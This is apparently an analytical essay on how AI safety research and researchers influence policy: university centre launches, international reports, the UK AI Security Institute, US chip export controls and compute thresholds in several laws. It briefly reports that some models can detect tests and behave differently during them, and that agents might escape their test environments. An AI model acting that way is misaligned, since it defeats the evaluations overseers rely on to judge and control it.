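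It is also hard to prove that advice stopped something. An official who deletes a clause after an expert's warning may leave no public record of the clause or the warning. India publicly dropped its permission requirement for untested models, but the protests came mainly from business. South Africa's panel has a simpler preventive task, which is to check that the sources in the next draft exist. That would be useful even if the department rejected all the panel's views on regulation, although it would not take seven experts to do it.

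The panel also helps Malatsi politically, whatever it advises. He told Rosman that the withdrawal had been a "very difficult, embarrassing moment", according to MyBroadband, and the names of seven respected experts make the next draft easier to defend. Weiss would recognise this as a political use of research. If the department publishes the panel's final opinion alongside the redraft, readers could see whether Malatsi also followed the advice.

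## What does a launch event change?

The University of Cape Town (UCT) launched an AI safety hub on 28 September 2025, while South African officials were still preparing the AI policy they later had to withdraw. British and Canadian officials spoke at the event, and the hub promised to influence policy across Africa. Six days earlier, at the United Nations in New York, campaigners had launched a public call for international limits on AI. Such events bring officials, funders and journalists together, but any effect on regulation depends on what people do afterwards.

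### What a launch can do

When a university launches a centre, officials have a reason to visit, funders have a date to announce money, and the centre's leaders put their aims on record. Publishing a report draws attention to its findings on a day its authors choose, often just before governments meet. A public call for action shows who supports a demand and may set a deadline that critics can later hold governments to.

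A launch event can't change a legal text, and a minister who praises the new centre there hasn't agreed to change one. Any change requires a formal procedure, in which legislators vote, a regulator adopts a rule within its powers, or governments negotiate an agreement and then apply it at home.

| What people launch | What the event can do | What still has to happen before a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
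| A centre | Attract officials, announce money and record aims | Researchers produce something useful, and someone with power over a rule adopts it |
| A report | Draw attention to its findings on a chosen date | Legislators or negotiators put a finding into a text |
| A public call | Show support for a demand and set a deadline | Governments negotiate, adopt and enforce an agreement |

### The African hub in Cape Town

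UCT launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security together with the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation. Jonathan Shock, interim director of UCT's AI initiative, told the audience that most work on AI safety had concerned threats to humanity's survival. He wanted more attention to problems African societies already face, such as election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs, the university's news service reported (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The main speaker, Technecultura founder Chinasa Okolo, called for tests of AI systems in several languages and for public participation in AI governance. She also asked how many Africans were shaping the agendas of the international AI summits.

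The foreign speakers were Emily Middleton, from the British ministry responsible for AI, and Maggie Gorman Vélez, from Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in poorer countries. Gorman Vélez described the hub as one of 13 laboratories in the AI for Development programme, which the Canadian body runs with British government money. Both governments therefore fund the programme, and funders commonly attend the opening of projects they support, so the speakers' presence is weak evidence that either government would take the hub's advice. Julius gives no budget for the hub, so it is difficult to judge how much work to expect from it.

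The hub's priorities for its first three years were research, policy influence, and training and other support for local expertise. It planned to work with existing networks, including Masakhane, which develops language technology for African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings African machine-learning researchers together. Shock hoped that within five years a network of African innovators would be building tools to address AI's risks. The university's vice-chancellor, Mosa Moshabela, spoke of leading Africa's contribution to AI safety. These aims are sensible, but none is tied to a specific law, public body or number of publications, so a single workshop for officials in 2028 could count as policy influence.

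South Africa's draft policy of April 2026 proposed a National AI Safety Institute little more than six months after the launch of the Cape Town hub, but the proposal is not clear evidence that the hub had succeeded. Britain and the United States had set up such institutes in 2023 and other countries had copied them, so South African officials could have got the idea without the hub.

The other event is the appointment of the panel that reviewed the draft. One member, Alison Gillwald, is at UCT, and two others, Benjamin Rosman and Vukosi Marivate, helped found the Deep Learning Indaba. All three had established reputations long before the hub existed, and the minister approached them himself. These connections show that the hub has well-placed colleagues and partners, but not that it secured the appointments or that its research reached the panel.

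The African Union adopted its AI strategy in July 2024, 14 months before the launch, so the hub cannot have shaped it, although the hub could still influence how governments carry it out. In South Africa, the next opportunity will come when the Cabinet releases the rewritten policy for comment. A submission from the hub would at least be a dated record of what it wanted, which anyone could compare with the final text. Research papers would fulfil a different promise, since officials may never read them.

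### Promises made before the work begins

Newcastle University approved its Centre for AI Safety about three months before the public launch. When it announced the approval, it already listed policy engagement alongside research and education, and said the centre would produce "frameworks and evidence" to support the governance of AI. It did not say which government department needed them or which rule they might change.

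A university has good reasons to promise "policy engagement" early. The Newcastle centre draws on all three of the university's faculties, and the term is broad enough to include both an engineer who tests medical software and a lawyer who studies liability. British universities also earn public funding for their impact outside academia, so a new centre has to consider that impact from the start. The promise carries little risk, because nobody has to specify in advance what would count as failure.

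The launch did attract a politician with some influence over AI policy, Chi Onwurah MP, who chairs the House of Commons committee that questions ministers about science and technology. Onwurah (2025) wrote that it was "fantastic to be back" at the university to launch the centre, and that AI should be built with people and not imposed on them. She also represents a Newcastle constituency, which could be enough to explain her attendance. It would be much stronger evidence of influence if her committee later called the centre's researchers as witnesses and repeated one of their recommendations, although the government could still reject the committee's advice.

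The Danish national centre, CAISA, gave outsiders more to check. University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* reported plans to have 20 people within a couple of months. Four pilot projects were already under way at the official opening because the centre's leaders had been preparing for months. CAISA's director, Rebecca Adler-Nissen, promised regular short briefs because many officials say they have no time to read academic articles or don't always understand them. Since the launch, she had been receiving about 40 emails a day from people who wanted to get involved.

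The publicity prompted those emails, and some may have led to useful collaborations. Outsiders can also count the briefs and see whether the Danish government renews the centre's three-year grant. A renewal would suggest that ministers valued the centre, but perhaps for training researchers or advising companies rather than for any effect on regulation.

### New York's testing centre

The Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), has had two launches in one year. According to SUNY, Governor Kathy Hochul announced its creation in January 2026 with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. She launched it again on 10 November, and *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) noted the earlier announcement. A day later, Hell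 Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) described the centre as still "set to launch by the new year". Press reports in November mentioned the same $30 million, along with $25 million from SUNY and the state, so adding up the sums from each announcement would count the gift twice.

The New York centre is unusual because a state government has given it the task of testing frontier models, but it may not be the first of its kind. SUNY called it the first independent AI research centre at any American public university, and Hell Gate called it the country's first academic centre focused on AI safety. However, Berkeley, a public university, has had Stuart Russell's centre since 2016.

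SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state to test advanced AI systems and companies' safety frameworks. They will use Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership between the state, universities and private donors. The interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. Morrisett gave the example of preventing AI agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them. Wing wants ways to detect whether large groups of autonomous agents are about to do harm, and to stop them.

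This remit has no legal force of its own. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the relevant powers to other bodies. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services carries out the law, and the attorney general can sue companies that break it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The office can also write detailed regulations (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The act's sections on transparency, reporting and rulemaking give the Binghamton centre no role. The law mentions universities only to exempt their academic research from its duties, and it also exempts Empire AI.

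The act also gives outsiders no right to test a model. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, state how far outside evaluators took part, but developers can choose those evaluators themselves. Binghamton's researchers can examine publicly available models within the companies' terms of use, but they need a developer's agreement to test a model before its release. The British institute was in much the same position in 2024, when many companies had not yet given it early access.

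Press reports differ on whether the centre will review companies' safety frameworks. Hell Gate wrote that companies will have to submit their frameworks to the state and that the centre's researchers will also assess them. Politico, as quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), wrote only that Hochul's office "hopes" the researchers will do so. Politico's wording fits the law better. The act requires large developers to publish their frameworks online, where anyone, including the researchers, can read them. But companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the public version.

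The state office will largely determine whether the centre sees more than the public does. The office may consider making companies send it their frameworks and additional information after serious incidents. It may also pass incident reports and summaries of risks from companies' internal use of models to "other governmental entities", though the act does not specify whether a research centre at a state university is one.

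The centre has no powers, but it has a clearer route to influencing a rule than the hub in Cape Town. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul announced the state office's first full-time employee only on 21 September 2026. The office will have to review incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. An office that small will probably need outside expertise, and the centre plans to have dozens of specialists. If the office adopted a reporting duty after a Binghamton test had exposed a specific gap, outsiders could compare the dates and wording to assess whether the test had influenced the duty. Binghamton University calls the centre "a research arm", which describes its status more accurately than the governor's promise to hold technology companies accountable.

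### Reports timed for summits

The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out on 3 February 2026, 13 days before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was due to begin. Fattahi (2026) called the timing deliberate in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary for a British research institute. Publishing just before a summit makes ministers more likely to be briefed on the report and journalists more likely to ask them about it.

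The same timing makes it harder for a report to change what a summit adopts. Diplomats usually negotiate a declaration for weeks or months before leaders arrive, and this report ran to 220 pages. India had already chosen "impact" as the summit's theme, with people, planet and progress as its main headings. Fattahi saw a tension between that approach, which emphasises development and wider access to AI, and the report's warning that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities.

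The day after the report appeared, Fattahi predicted that leaders would almost certainly adopt a declaration addressing that gap, but that binding commitments were unlikely. A general sentence about better safeguards in the declaration would be poor evidence that negotiators had used the report, because governments had discussed the same concern since the Bletchley summit in 2023 and could have written the sentence without it.

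The report's influence would be easier to trace through a more specific finding. The report warned that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a government had planned to rely on such tests and, after reading the report, added a duty to monitor models in use. That duty would be a logical response to the finding, and earlier drafts would show whether the government had already planned it. A summit declaration rarely contains that much detail, so national regulations may be a better place to look for the report's influence.

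The UN's scientific panel on AI left governments even less time. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva the following week, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments can prepare a speech in a few days, but their ministries can rarely agree on a new national position that quickly. The dialogue was in any case a forum for discussion and could not bind the countries that attended.

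One of the UN panel's main points was that policymakers need evidence but may have to act before it is clear. California's expert group had started from the same dilemma a year earlier, taking it from the first International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the three groups did not reach this conclusion independently. If the dilemma appears in a summit text, it will be hard to tell which of the three publications it came from.

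UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been the most visible user of the panel's work. When the report came out, he urged leaders to use its evidence to act together. In November he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he had championed the panel from the beginning, and he cannot make rules for member states.

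Shared evidence has not produced agreement among those states. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Guterres asked them in September to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Donald Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control itself, so a better-timed report would probably not have changed his position.

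### The call for red lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, had signed it, and Russell's Berkeley centre was one of the three organisers. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and on strong ways to enforce them.

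The call gave examples of possible limits but did not commit signatories to a fixed list. That made it easier to sign, because people who disagreed about autonomous weapons or surveillance could still support the general idea. It also left the hardest negotiation to governments.

Governments will almost certainly miss the call's deadline. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline is almost 11 months later than the call's, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything. The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems, which governments had not yet done.

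Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants at the summit there had urged support for a related idea, an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's Call to Action, however, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Many of the countries the UN hopes to involve are more immediately concerned with access to computing power than with a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI.

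The campaign may have helped keep the phrase "red lines" in use. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines and independent verification as several AI proposals reached the Human Rights Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But Türk could have used the phrase without the call, since it is common in diplomacy and Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. Ressa became co-chair of the UN panel with Bengio in 2026, which gives two of the call's supporters an official platform, though governments can ignore the panel.

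Campaigners can plan well and still miss a deadline. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still urging them to begin negotiations. The secretary-general has far better access to governments than any university centre, but he could not make them meet a deadline either. The deadline in the Red Lines call was still useful because it lets anyone judge the campaign against its stated goal.

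### Judging a launch a year later

A centre's leaders make their launch promises before they know which ones they will keep. That makes these promises a useful check on later claims of success, which usually leave out the failures. A year is often too short for a new statute, but it is long enough to answer some simpler questions:

- Which promises named a product, a date or a recipient, and has the organisation kept them?
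- Has the money arrived, and was it new or had someone already announced it?
- Have any officials who attended since asked for advice, and did they have another reason to be there, such as funding the project or representing the area?
- Does the organisation have a legal right to the information or access it needs, or does it depend on companies' consent?
- Has a draft rule gained a distinctive clause that matches the organisation's work, and had anyone else already proposed it?
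- If the launch set a deadline, what had governments formally adopted by that date?

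## What do researchers carry with them between centres, governments and panels?

A researcher who takes a government post works with officials every day, rather than for a few hours at a launch event. They bring concepts from earlier work, know whom to call for advice and have a view of which evidence to trust. The post also lets them commission more evidence of that kind and present it to ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited academics from its first months, and former staff of a Georgetown University centre helped to design the American controls on chip exports to China.

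### The academics who helped build the British institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. At the time, the science and technology ministry employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate in April to join the ministry. The taskforce reported that over the next 11 weeks it recruited a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

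Several of the recruits were academics. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. (Oxford had refused Allan Dafoe a similar arrangement when he wanted to combine GovAI with a job at DeepMind.) David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board, and other staff came from companies, non-profits and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academia, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, had joined to lead research on AI's effects on society.

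These researchers could now do work that is difficult to do at a university. Leading companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and the institute began testing some models before release. It also worked with more than 20 outside organisations, many of which helped build its tests. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, listed four subjects for testing: misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons; effects on society; models that act autonomously; and the strength of companies' safeguards. The choice matters because ministers will hear more about the dangers their own staff measure.

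The institute also provided the secretariat for the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. Bengio was thus advising the organisation that supported his report.

Most of this account comes from the institute's own progress reports, which also served as job advertisements. They are good evidence of who joined and what the institute began to test, but weaker evidence that the academics were responsible for those choices. Ministers had decided to fund an AI research team inside government before most of the academics arrived.

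### Jade Leung's route from Oxford to Downing Street

Jade Leung earned a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped found and lead GovAI while it was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and rose to lead its governance work, as UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) reported. She moved to the British taskforce in October 2023. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced her appointment as chief technology officer.

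In August 2025 she also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI. She reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She could therefore tell the Prime Minister about the institute's findings without going through layers of officials.

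Leung held both posts for 13 months. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from both at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She was also to take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

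In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building the institute, securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine, and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. A minister's farewell tribute is not a neutral record, and none of these achievements is a rule for AI developers. Britain passed no law on frontier models while she was the Prime Minister's adviser, so her influence can't be traced in a statute.

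GovAI's list of Leung's publications includes *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both from 2023. By early September that year, a month before she joined, the British government had used the term from the first paper to name its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and had made the second paper's method, testing for dangerous capabilities, the team's main work. If the papers influenced those decisions, officials must have read them or heard the ideas from someone else. Leung had also spent more than two years at OpenAI by then, and Hogarth introduced her as a recruit from that company, so not all the expertise she brought came from Oxford.

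The institute has lasted better than many of the advisory groups that academics join. It has served under three prime ministers, while Australia's temporary expert group lost its influence when one minister left. In late November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Starmer's successor about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

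On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement under which people would keep control of AI and independent experts could check developers' work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute briefed Burnham, but he also drew on conversations with the heads of AI companies. Still, this is the best evidence so far that the institute has influenced what a British government asks of other countries.

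The institute can brief a prime minister within days, but in Britain it still has no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased model. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British regulation.

### From CSET to the chip export controls

Researchers from CSET, the Georgetown centre, contributed more directly to a binding rule. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips, especially AI chips, and the equipment used to make them. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explained that the controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China.

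The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes in detail how this happened, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. While Jason Matheny was director of CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with other former CSET staff. They worked in the National Security Council and the White House science office, where Matheny held a senior post on technology and national security.

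Before Biden took office, his team had told the new recruits to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. Chhabra got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. That summer, before the decision was published, Matheny left for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

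The general policy was older than the researchers' jobs in government, though the order of events is consistent with a claim of influence. President Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it began using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to limit exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Wire China dates the CSET proposals to around the same time. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security set up by Congress also recommended controls, and its research leader, Chris McGuire, joined the administration too.

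The CSET reports therefore did not start the policy. Biden's team may have hired the researchers who wrote them partly because it already agreed with them. The researchers probably affected how far the controls went and how quickly the government adopted them. Trump's officials had mostly acted against particular companies, while the 2022 rules applied to all of China and covered chips as well as equipment. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the congressional commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* adds that scholars with a bold plan often join a government but rarely see it adopted so fast. Both articles rely heavily on former officials, who may overstate their own part.

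The controls were mainly meant to protect America's lead over China. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also saw them as a form of arms control. The officials hoped a shortage of chips would slow China's work on AI weapons and give governments time to agree on rules for such weapons.

The policy then spread to the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own exports after months of American pressure. This is not how Haas's theory of expert communities describes policies spreading. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI, and that the Japanese government could accept lost sales but not a conflict with the United States.

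Experts can also leave government, which may weaken policies that depend on them. During Trump's second term the National Security Council lost much of its technical expertise, and many export control specialists left the Commerce Department. In August 2025 the administration lifted its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, in return for 15% of the proceeds. At a later briefing held by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, one speaker said the administration now starts from the view that whatever is good for American companies is good for national security.

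The controls remain politically contested in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* describes a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry.

### The same people in several processes

Researchers can carry ideas from one country to another without joining a government, by helping to write several texts at once. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel worked on both the third draft of the EU code, published on 11 March 2025, and the Californian group's draft, published a week later.

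The table compares the names in the Californian report by Bommasani and colleagues, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The international report lists its 92 authors together, so an "author" may be a writer or an adviser.

| Person | California report | EU code | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Base and other posts |
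|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewed the draft | Chair | Chair | Montreal; co-chairs the UN panel; EU scientific panel; British institute's first advisory board |
| Rishi Bommasani | Lead writer | Vice-chair | Author | Stanford |
| Markus Anderljung | Reviewed the draft | Vice-chair | No | GovAI; EU scientific panel |
| Anka Reuel | Writing and editing group | Vice-chair | No | Stanford |
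| Daniel Privitera | No | Vice-chair | Author | KIRA Center |
| Marietje Schaake | No | Chair | Author | Stanford |
| Nuria Oliver | No | Co-chair | Author | ELLIS Alicante |
| Scott Singer | Lead writer | No | Author | Carnegie Endowment |
| Jessica Newman | Reviewed the draft | No | Author | Berkeley |
| Arvind Narayanan | Reviewed the draft | No | Author | Princeton |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | No | Vice-chair | No | Cambridge; helped set up the British institute |
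| Balaraman Ravindran | No | No | Author | IIT Madras; led the drafting of India's guidelines |

Seven of the EU code's 13 drafters also appear in the Californian report, the international report or both. Only Bengio and Bommasani worked on all three.

The roles differ greatly in influence. Bommasani was a lead writer in California, while Bengio and Anderljung were among 24 people who reviewed the draft, and the writers could ignore their comments. The people in the table also hold different views of the risks. Narayanan, for example, is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

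### How shared authors spread ideas and mistakes

Different governments' rules can become more alike without a treaty when the same people help write them. Someone who has spent months agreeing on a definition in Brussels has good reason to use it again in California, because it has already survived criticism from companies and lawyers. A company that has prepared documents for one government also has less reason to oppose a similar requirement elsewhere. Legislators in another country may then find the same idea in two official texts and take it for an international norm.

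The overlap shows in the concepts the texts use. Bommasani and colleagues used the first international report's definition of artificial general intelligence and its dilemma about acting before the evidence is clear. The third draft of the EU code contained a promise to take account of standards and metrics from AI safety institutes. Rajkumar, one of the code's drafters, had helped recruit the British institute's first researchers.

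It is harder to show that shared authors made the final rules more alike. Protection for independent researchers who test models appeared in the EU code's first draft and then in the Californian report. Bommasani and Reuel could have brought the idea from the EU to California, but many researchers already supported it, and Bommasani's working group in the EU dealt with transparency and copyright. Even if shared authors made the recommendations more alike, California's legislature left the protection out of SB 53.

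The same process can spread a mistake. Suppose three expert groups independently examine a false claim, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it. The chance that all three accept it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of the groups adopt the third's conclusion instead, the chance is 10%. A legislator who reads three agreeing reports will probably feel equally confident in both cases.

Testing before release is a possible example. The British institute tests models, the EU code requires companies to evaluate the most capable ones, and the Californian group wanted developers to publish more about their tests. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, all three approaches could miss the same danger. The 2026 international report warned about this problem, so a group with overlapping members can still correct itself, but by then the EU had finished its code and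 California had passed its law.

The chip controls show how quickly a technical limit can fail. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just outside the restrictions. The Commerce Department closed the gap a year later. If other governments had copied the original limit, each would have had to close the same gap separately.

### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

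Governments have three common safeguards against conflicts of interest. Disclosure means publishing a person's financial interests and other posts. Recusal means the person stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. A cooling-off period makes former officials wait before they take certain jobs.

In Britain, the Frontier AI Taskforce said all its appointments would follow the ministry's policy on conflicts of interest and the standard rules on jobs after government. Leung's most obvious potential conflict came from her previous job, which the rules on later jobs do not cover. She moved from OpenAI to an institute that tests models from leading AI companies. The announcements of her appointments in 2025 and 2026 mention no recusal from decisions about OpenAI, though she may have had a private arrangement that the public cannot check. The Cabinet Office did disclose that she would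 hold a Stanford fellowship alongside her government roles.

The EU's published conditions on financial interests and work for model providers were stricter. But they do not cover a person's stake in their own earlier work, such as the stake that four members of the scientific panel have in the code they helped draft.

In California, Bommasani and colleagues listed all the writers and reviewers, with employers for nearly all of them. Readers can use the list to find overlaps with other bodies, but they have to make the comparison themselves.

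Chhabra's career illustrates the purpose of a cooling-off period. He now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. He supported export controls long before he took that job, so the job cannot explain his view. The greater danger is that an official might soften a policy to please a future employer, and a cooling-off period makes that less tempting.

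The field is so small that if governments excluded everyone who had written about a proposal or advised another government on it, they would lose many of the people who understand it best. The organisers could instead list each expert's other advisory and drafting posts beside their name, along with any outside funder that paid for a placement in government. They could also ask at least one reviewer who had worked on none of the related texts to check the main technical assumptions.

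## How did a figure for computing power enter several countries' laws?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made companies report on any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU put a lower figure, 10²⁵, in its AI Act, while California and New York kept 10²⁶. Researchers had argued for compute thresholds before any of these governments adopted one, and the wording of the American texts shows that drafters copied from each other. There is much less evidence of why anyone chose these numbers.

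### Why researchers chose computing power

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, but a developer can estimate the computation needed for training in advance because it has to budget for the chips. A law that uses computation as its measure can therefore impose duties before a model is released, or even before it is trained. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that Markus Anderljung led and Jade Leung co-wrote, made early use of this advantage.

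The amount of computation used to train a model also gives some indication of its capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the thresholds rely on scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues described for language models in 2020. They found that models improved steadily at predicting text as developers used more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A very large training run is therefore a reason to check for new and possibly dangerous abilities.

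A high threshold also exempts most small developers, since few can afford enough computing power to cross it. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with American banking, where stricter supervision starts at $250 billion in assets.

These researchers considered computation an indirect measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk, and calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". The paper recommends using compute to pick out models for closer examination, and other thresholds for later decisions about safety.

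### How to count operations

A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is well above the EU's figure but about a third of the American figure of 10²⁶. The same model would need roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American figure.

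The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but "sparse" models use only some of them. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active at a time, the total drops to 3.6 × 10²⁴ and the model falls below both thresholds, although it still has 400 billion parameters. Counting is harder still when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, or uses one model to write training text for another. The law then has to specify whether the first model's computation counts towards the second's total.

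Biden's order also set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters, based on speed rather than total operations. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

### What each law requires

| Text | Threshold | Main duties above it | Evidence of where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, protection of the model and safety test results | None in the order |
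| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | The Act explains why it uses computation but not why it uses 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, plus annual revenue above $500 million for stricter duties | Publish basic facts and report critical incidents; large developers must also publish safety plans | Wording identical to the federal order |
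| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents | The same number in an earlier version of the bill; SB 53 as a model for the final text |

The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, published the following month, noted that no known model had crossed 10²⁶. The order's main threshold therefore probably covered few models, if any, although companies also had to report planned training.

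In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. Its 2025 guidelines added a much lower threshold, 10²³, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

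### Where the numbers came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out three months before Biden's order and could have influenced it, but officials could also have heard the idea from AI companies. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, and the White House was negotiating voluntary safety commitments with those companies that same summer. The lead author's organisation, GovAI, had left Oxford in 2021, so the paper is at best a partial success for university centres.

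Fuller academic analysis came too late to shape the first two thresholds. In May 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reported that regulators increasingly relied on such thresholds but that academic literature about them was scarce. The American order was seven months old by then, and EU negotiators had agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* praised the US and the EU for using computation mainly to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but that praise came after the figures were set and does not show that researchers had suggested them.

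The borrowing is easier to trace in California. SB 53 covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order used exactly those words, and so did SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Drafters working independently are unlikely to have chosen the same number and the same phrase.

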